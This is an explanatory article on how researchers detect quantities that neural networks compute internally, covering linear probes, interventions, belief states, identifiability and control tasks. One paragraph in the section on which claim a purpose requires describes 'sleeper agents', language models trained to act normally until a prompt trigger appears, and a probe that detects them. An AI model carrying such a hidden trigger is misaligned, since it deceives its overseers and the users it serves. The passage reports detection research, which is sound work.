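# Detecting unobserved intermediate quantities inside neural networks

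## What an unobserved intermediate quantity is

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of simple arithmetic steps. Its designers choose the overall layout and collect examples of inputs paired with correct outputs, called labels. A training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to the labels. The procedure doesn't specify how the network should get from input to output, so the network may compute quantities along the way that nobody supplied. A network that predicts the motion of a planet might compute a mass, and one that predicts the next move in a chess transcript might compute the positions of the pieces. Researchers want to know when this happens, but the obvious tests give false positives.

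### Layers and hidden states

A neural network does its arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers), combines its entries using the network's weights, and passes on a new vector. The network's hidden state at a given layer is the vector computed there for a given input. It is called "hidden" because it is neither the input nor the output, but anyone with a copy of the network can print it out.

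Much of the research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence, and it has a separate hidden state for every position in the sequence as well as for every layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

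The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part then transforms the information at each position. Because a layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, old information can remain long after it stops being useful.

### The definition, and an example with two solutions

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, define an intermediate as a quantity that a transformer uses during its computation but that is neither a direct input nor a direct output. If X is the input, Y the output and g the method, then

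Y = g(X, I)

where I is the intermediate. Training pushes Y towards the label, so the definition also rules out anything the labels already contain.

Their simplest case is the rule y = wx, where the multiplier w changes from one problem to the next. The network is given x₁, y₁ and x₂ and must predict y₂. Take x₁ = 2, y₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5. One network could divide y₁ by x₁ to get w = 3, then multiply by x₂ to get 15. Another could divide x₂ by x₁ to get 2.5, then multiply by y₁ to get 15. Only the first network has w as an intermediate, but the two methods give the same answer whenever x₁ is not zero. Correct answers, however many, therefore do not show that a network computed w. When Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 small transformers on a longer version of this task, w was readable in some but not in others.

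Language models show the same split. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) asked models two-step questions, such as finding a film's director and then the director's year of birth. They translated the hidden states at each layer into words to check whether the intermediate answer appeared. When Llama 3 (3B), a small model from Meta, correctly gave the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym appeared first. But the director was not detectable when the model correctly gave the year of birth of a film's director. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.22).

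Running more input-output tests does not help either. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have identical statistics at the moment of reading. They proved that the two cannot be told apart by setting the input and reading the output at that moment, however many trials are run, whereas recording a single internal unit distinguishes them in about 17 trials. They also trained 30 networks to report whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached perfect accuracy, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

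### Encoded, computed, used

So the evidence has to come from inside the network. Saying a network "has" w can mean three things about its internals, each stronger than the last.

The weakest is that the hidden state encodes w, meaning that someone can read w off it. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a quantity from the hidden states of a network whose weights they leave frozen. A linear probe may use only a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries plus a constant. For numerical quantities the usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions account for:

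R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used a linear probe to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, processes text broken into lines of fixed width. Placing the line breaks requires the number of characters so far on the line, but the model's input is a series of code numbers for chunks of text and doesn't include that count. A linear probe after the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the probe's success suggests the count is laid out along a straight line, whereas they found a curve twisting through six dimensions.

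The second claim is that the network computed w. Testing it requires comparing the probe's score on the hidden state with the score of the same probe trained on the raw input, because the input may already contain the quantity in an easy form. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) calls an internal model "learned" only if no equally simple function gets the same thing from the input. In the example, division is not a weighted sum, so a linear probe cannot get w from the raw numbers 2, 6 and 5 across problems in which all three vary widely. If the probe succeeds on the hidden state, the layers in between have done some of the computation. The paper also suggests trying the probe on a network with random weights.

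They also require that no simple function of the output give the quantity, a condition they call "emergent". In the example, a network that never computed w may still hold both the answer 15 and the input 5 close to the output. A probe flexible enough to divide would then recover w from them, since 15/5 is 3.

The third claim is that the network uses w to compute its output. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they change a hidden state during a run to see how the output responds. If they change the 3 to a 4 in the first network, it should answer 20. The second network has no 3 to change, and changing its 2.5 to a 4 would give 24. Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the character count by replacing the part of the hidden state that carries it with the average for a different count, and this changed where the model chose to break the line.

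A network can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Li and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which one half of a hidden state contains the quantity and the later layers read only the other half. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports mismatches in both directions in networks that predict how objects move after a simulated robot finger pushes them. In one network, linear probes recovered drag (how quickly a sliding object slows down) far less accurately than the observations allowed, yet the glide distance it forecast fell with drag at almost exactly the true rate. Another network was trained to predict the physical parameters along with its other targets. A probe read drag from it almost perfectly, but its forecast distance increased with drag when it should have decreased. The first network shows that a low probe score is poor evidence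 that a network ignores a quantity.

### Which claim a purpose requires

For some purposes, it is enough that a network encodes a quantity, even if the network doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A linear detector on the hidden states separated triggered from ordinary prompts with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%. Such a detector only has to flag the right prompts, and it can do that by reading a by-product that plays no part in the bad behaviour.

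To explain why a model behaves well, an auditor needs more than the behaviour itself, which is weak evidence about whether some other mechanism produces it. Barez and colleagues list judging a model's safety from probe results among the inappropriate uses of probes. For example, if a probe finds that a model encodes a customer's ethnicity, the auditor has learned that the information is available but still has to test whether it affects the decision.

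Scientists hope to train a network on data from some field, look inside it, and find a quantity or law that people can use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that a mechanism found this way can suggest hypotheses about the field but can't prove them, since the network may make its predictions in a way quite unlike the process that produced the data. The second network in the example would mislead a physicist in this way, because it predicts y₂ perfectly but its intermediate quantity, 2.5, reflects which two values of x somebody happened to pick. Even when a network demonstrably uses a quantity, scientists need to check that quantity separately against new measurements.

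### Quantities the input fixes, and quantities it only constrains

The input fully determines some intermediate quantities. A list of chess moves determines the position of every piece, and a passage of text determines the number of characters since the last line break. In the example, the values 2 and 6 determine that w is 3.

For other quantities, the input only narrows down the possible values. This would be true of w if y₁ had a little measurement noise, since a reading of 6 could then come from w = 3 or from w = 2.9 and an error of 0.2. More pairs of x and y would improve the estimate but never make it exact. A chess player's skill is another such quantity, because a strong player and a weak one can make the same thirty moves. The mass of an object that a robot carries is a third. *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026) describes a network that summarizes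 a robot's recent movements in a short vector, which turned out to vary mainly with the mass of the load. The vectors for different masses fell in partly overlapping regions, probably because the vector also depends on what the robot has been doing.

Both sorts can occur in one network. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million chess games. In the larger model, linear probes classified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy and classified players as weak or strong (below 1550 or above 2050 Elo) with 90.5% accuracy. The same probes on a network of the same design with random weights got 74.7% and 69.3%. Training clearly adds something in both cases, but much less than the first two figures suggest on their own.

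What counts as a good score depends on which sort of quantity is being probed. An R² of 1 is possible in principle if the input fixes the quantity, but if the input only constrains it, the maximum is lower and has to be estimated. Tan and colleagues estimated it by training a separate estimator directly on their robot's observations. The estimator predicted the objects' stiffness with an R² of 0.78, and a linear probe on the best of their networks reached 0.50. Compared with 0.78, the probe recovered a fair amount of the available information, though Tan and colleagues point out that 0.78 is the result of one estimator and not a proven limit.

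### Absent from the inputs, but never independent of them

The network is not given w, the board position or the mass directly. If its weights are fixed and it uses no randomness, its hidden state is a function of the input, so any information the hidden state contains about a particular case came from the input. Finding such a quantity in the hidden state with a probe therefore does not prove that the network computed it.

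Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, state this with the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Write I(T; S) for the mutual information between a quantity T and an input S, that is, how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about T. If R is a hidden state calculated from S, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Processing can lose information about T but cannot add any. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer language model gives different prompts different hidden states with probability one, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. The hidden states therefore preserve all the information in the prompt, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. In principle, any quantity the prompt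 determines can be recovered from the hidden states, even in an untrained network.

This makes it almost pointless to ask whether the information is in the network. Networks can differ in how simple a probe can be and still recover it, but sometimes a simple probe works on the raw input too. Li and colleagues give an example from dynamical systems theory. Suppose n numbers describe the state of a system (two for a pendulum, its angle and its speed) and a network sees only one measurement at each moment. By a theorem of Floris Takens, a window of 2n + 1 successive measurements generally contains a smooth, reversible image of the full state. Recovering the pendulum's angle and speed from the network may therefore look like evidence of learning even though five successive measurements already contain both.

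Correlated observables can also cause false positives. A correlated observable is a feature that is easy to compute from the input and varies with the candidate quantity, so a probe may detect the feature and appear to have found the quantity. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, from the prompt alone, whether a model's program will pass its tests. Prompt length by itself predicts this better than random guessing. The same problem can arise in the y = wx example if a researcher draws w uniformly between 1 and 5 but lets x₁ vary only between 1.9 and 2.1. Then y₁ is always close to 2w, and y₁/2 predicts w with an R² of about 0.99. A linear probe would reach that score in both networks, including the one that never divides y₁ by x₁, because it can predict w from a copy of y₁.

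## When prediction requires the quantity, and how far it can be pinned down

Researchers can predict some intermediate quantities from the training data alone. A theorem identifies which facts about the past a network needs to predict a sequence well, but not how the network stores them. The data may not even contain enough information to separate some pairs of quantities, such as the stiffness of a spring and the mass attached to it.

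### What a good predictor has to remember

Suppose someone out of sight tosses one of two coins and calls out the results. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10%. After each toss, the person has a 10% chance of switching to the other coin. A listener starts out thinking A and B are equally likely and has to give the probability of heads on the next toss.

If the first toss is heads, the probability of coin A rises to

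(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

The possible swap lowers it to

0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.82

and the probability that the next toss is heads is

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

After the next toss, the listener does the same calculation with 0.82 in place of 0.5. Counting heads is not enough because the order matters. Heads then tails leaves the probability of A at 0.37, while tails then heads leaves it at 0.63. But the listener can forget the tosses, since the current probability of A contains everything in them that helps predict future tosses. Researchers call it a belief state, meaning the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to the unobserved conditions of a source. The tosses determine this belief even though they never show for certain which coin is in use, so the belief is the quantity to look for in a network trained on such tosses.

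For the general case, *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) groups together all histories that lead to the same probabilities for every possible future. It proves that knowing a history's group is as good for prediction as knowing the whole history, and that any other summary that predicts as well must also distinguish the groups. A predictor with the lowest possible loss (the penalty that training reduces) therefore has to distinguish histories from different groups, but not histories within the same group. If the coins swapped with probability 0.5, all histories would lead to the same probabilities, so the listener could forget everything.

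This holds for a predictor of the whole future. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that a predictor of only the next few symbols can merge histories that diverge later. That may be why some models trained on the board game Othello recover only enough of the board to tell which moves are legal. Language models train only on the next symbol, so it isn't obvious that they need to keep such histories separate. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain why they might. Two histories can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for a later one, which the network will also have to predict. A recurrent network passes a single vector from each step to the next, so it cannot recover a distinction once it has dropped it. A transformer can go back to the earlier symbols, so Shai and colleagues treat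 the requirement as a hypothesis to test in transformers.

The requirement is also weaker for predictors that are not optimal. In the coin example, a predictor that uses only the last toss has an average loss of 0.80 bits per toss, and one that uses the last two has a loss of 0.77. A network can therefore score quite well by remembering only the last few tosses instead of tracking the full belief.

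### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three unobserved conditions and three symbols. A belief about Mess3 consists of the probabilities of the three conditions, which add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that sequences of symbols can produce form a fractal. The researchers calculated the exact belief for every input, then fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in the network's final hidden state to the three probabilities. The fractal appeared in the fitted points and sharpened during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the data reproduced it on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so it cannot produce the fractal from arbitrary data. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025),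 in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, later tried the same regression on untrained networks and got much larger errors.

Mess3 has a weakness as a test, though, because its beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are linear functions of each other, so no linear probe can tell them apart (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*). The coins have the same problem, since the probability of heads is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the belief in A. In such cases, a probe that finds the belief may only have found the network's output in different units, rather than an intermediate quantity.

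A second source avoids this. It produces bits in threes: two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows a new triple is about to start gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 1. Someone who knows the triple has begun with a 0 gives the same chance, but also knows the next two bits will be equal. The two beliefs differ even though they give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues could not find the 36 possible beliefs in any single layer of a transformer trained on this source, but found them when they joined the hidden states of all layers. Distances between the fitted points matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31. This is better evidence than the Mess3 fractal, although joining the layers also gives the regression several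 times as many inputs. It also means that probing only the last layer can miss a belief, because the network can drop a distinction once it is no longer needed for the current prediction.

Even where the theory is right about the belief, a particular layer may contain something else. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 and found a different fractal between attention and the MLP. The exact calculation processes symbols one at a time, but attention processes them in parallel, so it adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with weights that shrink with distance. The MLP then turns the sum into the exact belief.

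On the coins, their formula starts at 0.5, adds 0.32 if the last toss was heads and 0.256 if the one before was heads, and subtracts the same amounts for tails. Two heads give 1.076, which is too high to be a probability; the exact belief is 0.88. Yet across the four possible pairs of tosses, weighted by how often they occur, a straight-line fit from the sum to the exact belief has an R² of 0.98. A probe would therefore appear to find the belief even where the network has only a weighted sum of the raw tosses.

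Real data usually comes from several processes at once. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined five independent sources into one stream of 432 symbols, with nothing in the data to mark the five parts. Tracking every combination of the sources' conditions takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each source separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the hidden states, compared with the 135 needed if the networks had tracked the combinations. The researchers then added noise that made the beliefs about the five sources depend on one another, so that separate tracking lost information. The networks still used about ten dimensions early in training and expanded only later. A network that does not yet predict optimally may therefore store something simpler than the exact belief.

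In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this to two sources that react to each other. Linear probes recovered the belief about each source with an R² of at least 0.992. They also replaced the belief about one source with the belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited output and the prediction that the new belief implies, though the edit did not work for every process they tried.

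All these networks were trained on the source itself. Balcells and colleagues instead gave six already trained language models long strings of the letters F, Q and V from 40 sources, 30 of them newly designed, and probed the hidden states after 15,000 letters. The best layer predicted the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the source. In two of the four families of sources, the hidden states predicted the belief better than the true next-letter probabilities did, so the probe had not merely found the output. But in three of the four families, the probes also scored surprisingly well when the models processed strings in which every letter was independent or depended only on the letter before. Much of the score must therefore come from a general record of recent letters, and only the excess over the scores on these simpler strings is evidence of a belief. This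 excess was larger for the sources where it should be according to the theory.

Nobody knows the unobserved conditions behind ordinary text, so researchers cannot calculate the beliefs in advance. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged in triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents and found 13 candidates. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary because features can span such a shape even when a point's position within it predicts nothing that the individual features don't.

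### Why information content cannot settle it

The belief in coin A is a function of the tosses, so a network that merely copies the tosses into its hidden state contains the belief, in the sense that a good enough probe could compute it. Pimentel and colleagues' data-processing argument shows that the same is true of every quantity the input determines, provided that the hidden state preserves the input. A perfect probe's score would therefore measure only how far the input determines the quantity, which is a property of the data and would be the same for any network that preserves its input.

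In practice, a probe's score depends on both how much information there is and how easy it is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues compared hidden states from BERT, an early language model, with fastText vectors, which represent a word in the same way whatever sentence it appears in. When the task was to label the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's hidden states gave at most 12% more information. When the task was to label parts of speech, they gave more in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish the estimate was 4% lower, but the hidden states cannot actually contain less information, because they determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. The probe had too few examples to learn how to extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues urge researchers to study ease of extraction, but do not define it.

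*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* reports that a simple probe on an untrained BERT with random weights classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews better than chance. The paper treats inferring "the network computes this" from "a probe can decode this" as an error separate from ordinary statistical noise, and recommends comparisons with randomized networks as a partial remedy.

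Researchers usually require a quantity to be easy to extract by allowing only linear probes. But the theory of prediction requires only that the network have the information, not that it represent it linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear representation in trained transformers is therefore an experimental finding, and a failed linear probe does not prove that a network lacks the belief.

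### Different quantities that serve equally well

Suppose a network uses something equivalent to the belief in coin A. It could store the probability b, or 1 − b, or the log-odds, log(b / (1 − b)). The log-odds would be convenient because each head adds log 9 and each tail subtracts log 9, before the adjustment for a possible swap. Each of these quantities determines the others, and later layers can learn to use whichever they receive. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the simplest perfect summary of the past is unique only up to an invertible function.

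This is a problem of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the available data allow only one answer. A linear probe for b will score below 1 on a network that stores the log-odds of b, even though b can be calculated exactly from them. If the probe succeeds, its success doesn't show whether the network stores b, 1 − b or 10b, because a linear probe can fit any change of scale or offset. Researchers can allow more flexible conversions, but without a limit on them, the claim that a network contains b becomes trivial, because under mild assumptions some alignment map will match any algorithm to any network.

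Sometimes even the list of unobserved conditions is not unique, because infinitely many sources can produce sequences with the same statistics. Riechers and colleagues trained networks on a sequence that no source with finitely many conditions can produce, but which has a compact description borrowed from quantum mechanics. In that description, the state of the observer's knowledge is a point in a disc, and the networks' hidden states matched it, although nothing quantum happens in the networks. The compact quantity therefore need not be a set of probabilities over nameable conditions. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any pair of linked sequences can be described as two agents reacting to each other, so separate representations of two agents do not show that two agents produced the data.

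Data can also determine a combination of quantities without determining each one. A weight on a frictionless spring accelerates at −(k/m)x, where k is the spring's stiffness, m the mass and x the displacement. A spring with k = 2 and m = 1 therefore moves exactly like one with k = 4 and m = 2. A network trained only on positions can learn k/m, but not k or m separately.

A probe for k will still get a positive score. If log k and log m are independent and have the same standard deviation, log(k/m) predicts log k with an R² of 0.5. If the standard deviation of log m is a tenth that of log k, the R² is 0.99. Neither score is evidence that the network separated k from m, which it could not have done.

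Statisticians met the same difficulty in independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent hidden causes from a mixture of them, such as the separate voices in a recording. Recovery is possible if the mixture is a weighted sum and the causes do not follow a normal distribution, but Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that it is generally impossible if the mixture can be nonlinear. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result about representations that give each cause its own coordinate. Any two or more independent causes can be scrambled in infinitely many ways that make every new coordinate depend on every original cause but leave the overall distribution unchanged.

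The simplest case has two independent causes, z₁ and z₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Then

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

are also independent and standard normal. Any data that z₁ and z₂ could have produced, u₁ and u₂ could have produced too. For other distributions, one can first convert each cause to a normal one, apply the same scrambling and convert back. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models by six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

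The theorem applies to a learner that sees only unordered samples and makes no assumptions about the causes or the mixture. Labels for some of the causes can remove the ambiguity. So can knowing how a cause affects the data, or that two samples share a cause, such as two video frames of the same object. The order of the samples can also help. Suppose z₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value one step later, z₂ has a correlation of 0.1 with its own, and z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated with each other across steps. Then u₁ at one step has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 with u₂ at the next, so requiring the recovered causes to be independent of each other across steps rules out u₁ and u₂. If z₁ and z₂ were equally persistent, the correlation between u₁ and u₂ would be zero and the ambiguity would return.

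Networks that predict sequences have this kind of help. They may also tend towards one solution over another that fits equally well, but Locatello and colleagues stress that such a tendency leads to the true causes only if it suits the data. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues found that networks tend to track sources separately, which suits independent sources. But early in training, the networks also did this when noise had made separate tracking inaccurate, so separate directions in a hidden state are weak evidence of separate causes in the world.

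Intervening on the system that produces the data can resolve what watching it leaves open. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, states the general point: without interventions or further assumptions, learning to predict what happens does not determine what would have happened under a different action. For the spring, the experimenter can attach a known extra mass M. If r is the ratio k/m before and r′ the ratio k/(m + M) after, then

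m = M r′ / (r − r′)

Adding a mass M = 1 lowers the ratio of stiffness k to total mass from 2 to 1 for the spring with m = 1, and from 2 to 1.33 for the spring with m = 2. If a network is shown a spring's motion before and after an earlier addition and has to predict the motion after this one, it needs to separate m from k. A network trained only on undisturbed springs needs only the ratio k/m.

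## Decoding the quantity with probes, and testing the probe

Researchers usually look for a candidate quantity by training a probe on a network's hidden states. A high score may mean that the network computes the quantity, but the probe may instead have learned the task by itself, or the input may have passed through the network almost unchanged. A high score may also mean very little if somebody tried thousands of candidates and kept the best one.

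### Fitting a probe

To look for the multiplier w in a network trained on the y = wx task, a researcher runs the network on a few thousand problems for which she knows w and saves the hidden state at one layer and one position for each problem. The last position is a natural choice because the network predicts y₂ there. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether language models contain information about a text's authorship, uses the last position of the prompt for the same reason. Some studies instead average the hidden states over all positions.

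Next, she fits a linear map from the hidden state h to w. If a is a list of probe weights, one for each entry of h, and c is a constant, the fit minimises

Σ (w − a·h − c)² + λ‖a‖²

where the sum runs over the training problems. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises large weights. Without the second term, a probe on hidden states of 512 numbers could almost always fit 400 training problems perfectly, even if random numbers took the place of w. A larger λ makes such a fit more costly. Researchers call this regularisation, and they usually choose λ by trying several values on part of the training data. If the quantity is a category, such as a weak or a strong player, they use logistic regression, which predicts a probability for each category.

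Finally, she scores the probe on problems that played no part in the fit. A random split can still put closely related examples in both sets. Two positions from one chess game have the same players and similar hidden states, so a probe trained on the first can get the second right by recognising the game. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning would produce the correct answer if copied into a run that answers directly. States from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so they split the data by question to keep test questions out of the training set. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored 0.84 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

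The choice of layer also matters, because probing every layer and reporting only the best result gives a researcher many chances to find a good one. *Represented but misread* avoids this in comparisons between models by always probing the layer two thirds of the way through the network.

Even a careful split only tests the probe on more data of the same kind. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes trained to predict how well an essay's writer knows a language do not carry over to essays from other collections. A probe that fails in this way has probably learned something specific to one collection, such as its essay topics.

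### Why the probe is usually linear

A linear probe can do very little by itself, so it relies on the network for any harder step, as the example of dividing y₁ by x₁ showed. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) gives this reason for using linear probes on a chess-playing network, where the position of the pieces is not a linear function of the list of moves. A linear probe also provides a direction in the hidden state that researchers can later use to edit the quantity.

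A network may contain a quantity in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several such cases. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and some place the numbers they are adding on a spiral. A type of recurrent network encodes a symbol's position in a sequence by the length of a vector, so successive positions lie on nested shells.

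A low probe score can be misleading. Suppose the days of the week are numbered 0 to 6 and the hidden state represents them as seven equally spaced points on a circle. The hidden state determines the day exactly, but the best linear prediction of the day's number has an R² of only 0.66, because day 6 lies next to day 0. A linear probe that treats the days as seven separate categories would classify every day correctly.

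A failed probe may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong version of the quantity. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello in which linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99%. A piece's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two gives the colour. Karvonen avoided this problem in chess by fitting one set of probes at White's moves and another at Black's.

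A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can decode quantities encoded along circles and spirals. But it can also do some of the computation itself, so a good score is weaker evidence about the network under study.

### Player skill in a chess-playing network

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from the activations of chess networks that weren't given the players' ratings. The probe used turns 25 to 35, since skill is hard to judge earlier in the game. Its average error was 150 Elo points, not much better than the 215 points for a probe on a network with random weights. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a probe could keep its error fairly low by always guessing near the middle.

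Karvonen therefore switched to distinguishing weak players from strong ones, and the larger network's probe reached 90.5% on this test. The probe on a second, smaller network reached 88.6%, compared with 70.2% with random weights. The difference is clearer on this test, but the test excludes players rated between 1550 and 2050, who are the hardest to classify and make up most of the data.

The skill probes were most accurate at the final layer, while the board probes were most accurate in the middle and later layers. Karvonen suggests that the network estimates skill in parallel with the board and the possible moves, and that the estimate affects the choice of move near the final layer. However, the skill probes on the random networks also improved with depth, and Karvonen has no explanation for this. Probe accuracy that rises from layer to layer is therefore not good evidence by itself that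 the layers are computing the quantity.

In an accompanying post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen gave the network games that began with 20 random moves. The probe classified 99.4% of the White players in these games as weak, which is consistent with the network encoding random moves as a sign of poor play. But the probe could output only two labels and was not trained on such games, so this result is weaker evidence than its score on ordinary games.

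Davis and colleagues cite Karvonen's work on skill, but they probe for the pieces on the board. The closest later study of skill is *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which examined Maia-2, a network that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. Maia-2 receives the rating as an input, so the rating is not an intermediate quantity. This let the researchers change the rating while keeping the position fixed, and see what happened to the hidden states.

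One study used positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. Maia-2 chose the best move 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4% of the time between 1800 and 1999. Yet linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, were about 96% accurate on average at every rating. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of probe accuracy across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points.

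Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the hidden state into a move. Accuracy in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The hidden states must already have contained most of the information needed to find the best move, even though the original network usually played a different one. This fits Karvonen's suggestion that skill affects move selection more than the network's representation of the board. The result doesn't show where in Maia-2 skill affects move selection, since the rating enters at every transformer block.

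### Scene depth in an image generator

Stable Diffusion generates images by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a written description. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether version 1 of the model encodes depth, meaning how far each part of the scene is from the viewer. This version was trained without explicit information about depth.

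They generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each and labeled the depth of every pixel using MiDaS, a separate network that estimates depth from a single image. They removed distorted images, images with no depth and some others, then used 246 of the remaining 617 for training and 371 for testing. They fitted a separate linear probe for each combination of 16 layers and 15 steps. Each probe predicted depth at every point on a coarse grid, which they then enlarged to the size of the image.

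At the last step, the probes on the later layers had an average error of 0.47 (root mean squared error, in MiDaS's relative units). The best probe on a randomised network had an error of 0.95. This comparison favours the randomised network, because it uses that network's best result but an average for the later-layer probes. A related probe for separating the main object from the background scored 0.85 on a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.30 for the randomised network.

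By step 5, the probe's error had already fallen to 0.53, although the picture still looked like noise to a person. When Chen and colleagues ran MiDaS on the unfinished pictures, it failed until step 11. They also probed the part of the system that turns the generator's compressed image into pixels, where the error was 0.96 at step 5 and 0.84 at the end. Depth was therefore much easier to read from the generator's hidden states than from the image it was working on.

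These probes predict MiDaS's estimates of depth, including its mistakes. They may also rely partly on features that vary with depth, such as position in the image, since the bottom of a photograph usually shows things close to the camera. *CleanDIFT* (2024) addressed the first problem by fitting linear depth probes to a later version of Stable Diffusion using NYUv2, a collection of indoor photographs with sensor-measured depths. A version of the generator adapted to process images without added noise gave much better depth maps than the standard one. *TIDE* (2025) also found features related to three-dimensional structure in a generator of a different design. Both studies support the claim that image generators encode depth, but neither was designed to test whether the generators need it to produce a picture.

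### How much the probe learns by itself

One way to measure a probe's own contribution is to give it a task that the network cannot have learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They probed ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be a preposition. Since the tags are arbitrary, the probe can only succeed by working out which word it has been given and memorising the tag for that word. They define

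selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the second could have learned almost any labelling of the words.

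In a harder task, the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The simplest probe had a selectivity of 6.6. The probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

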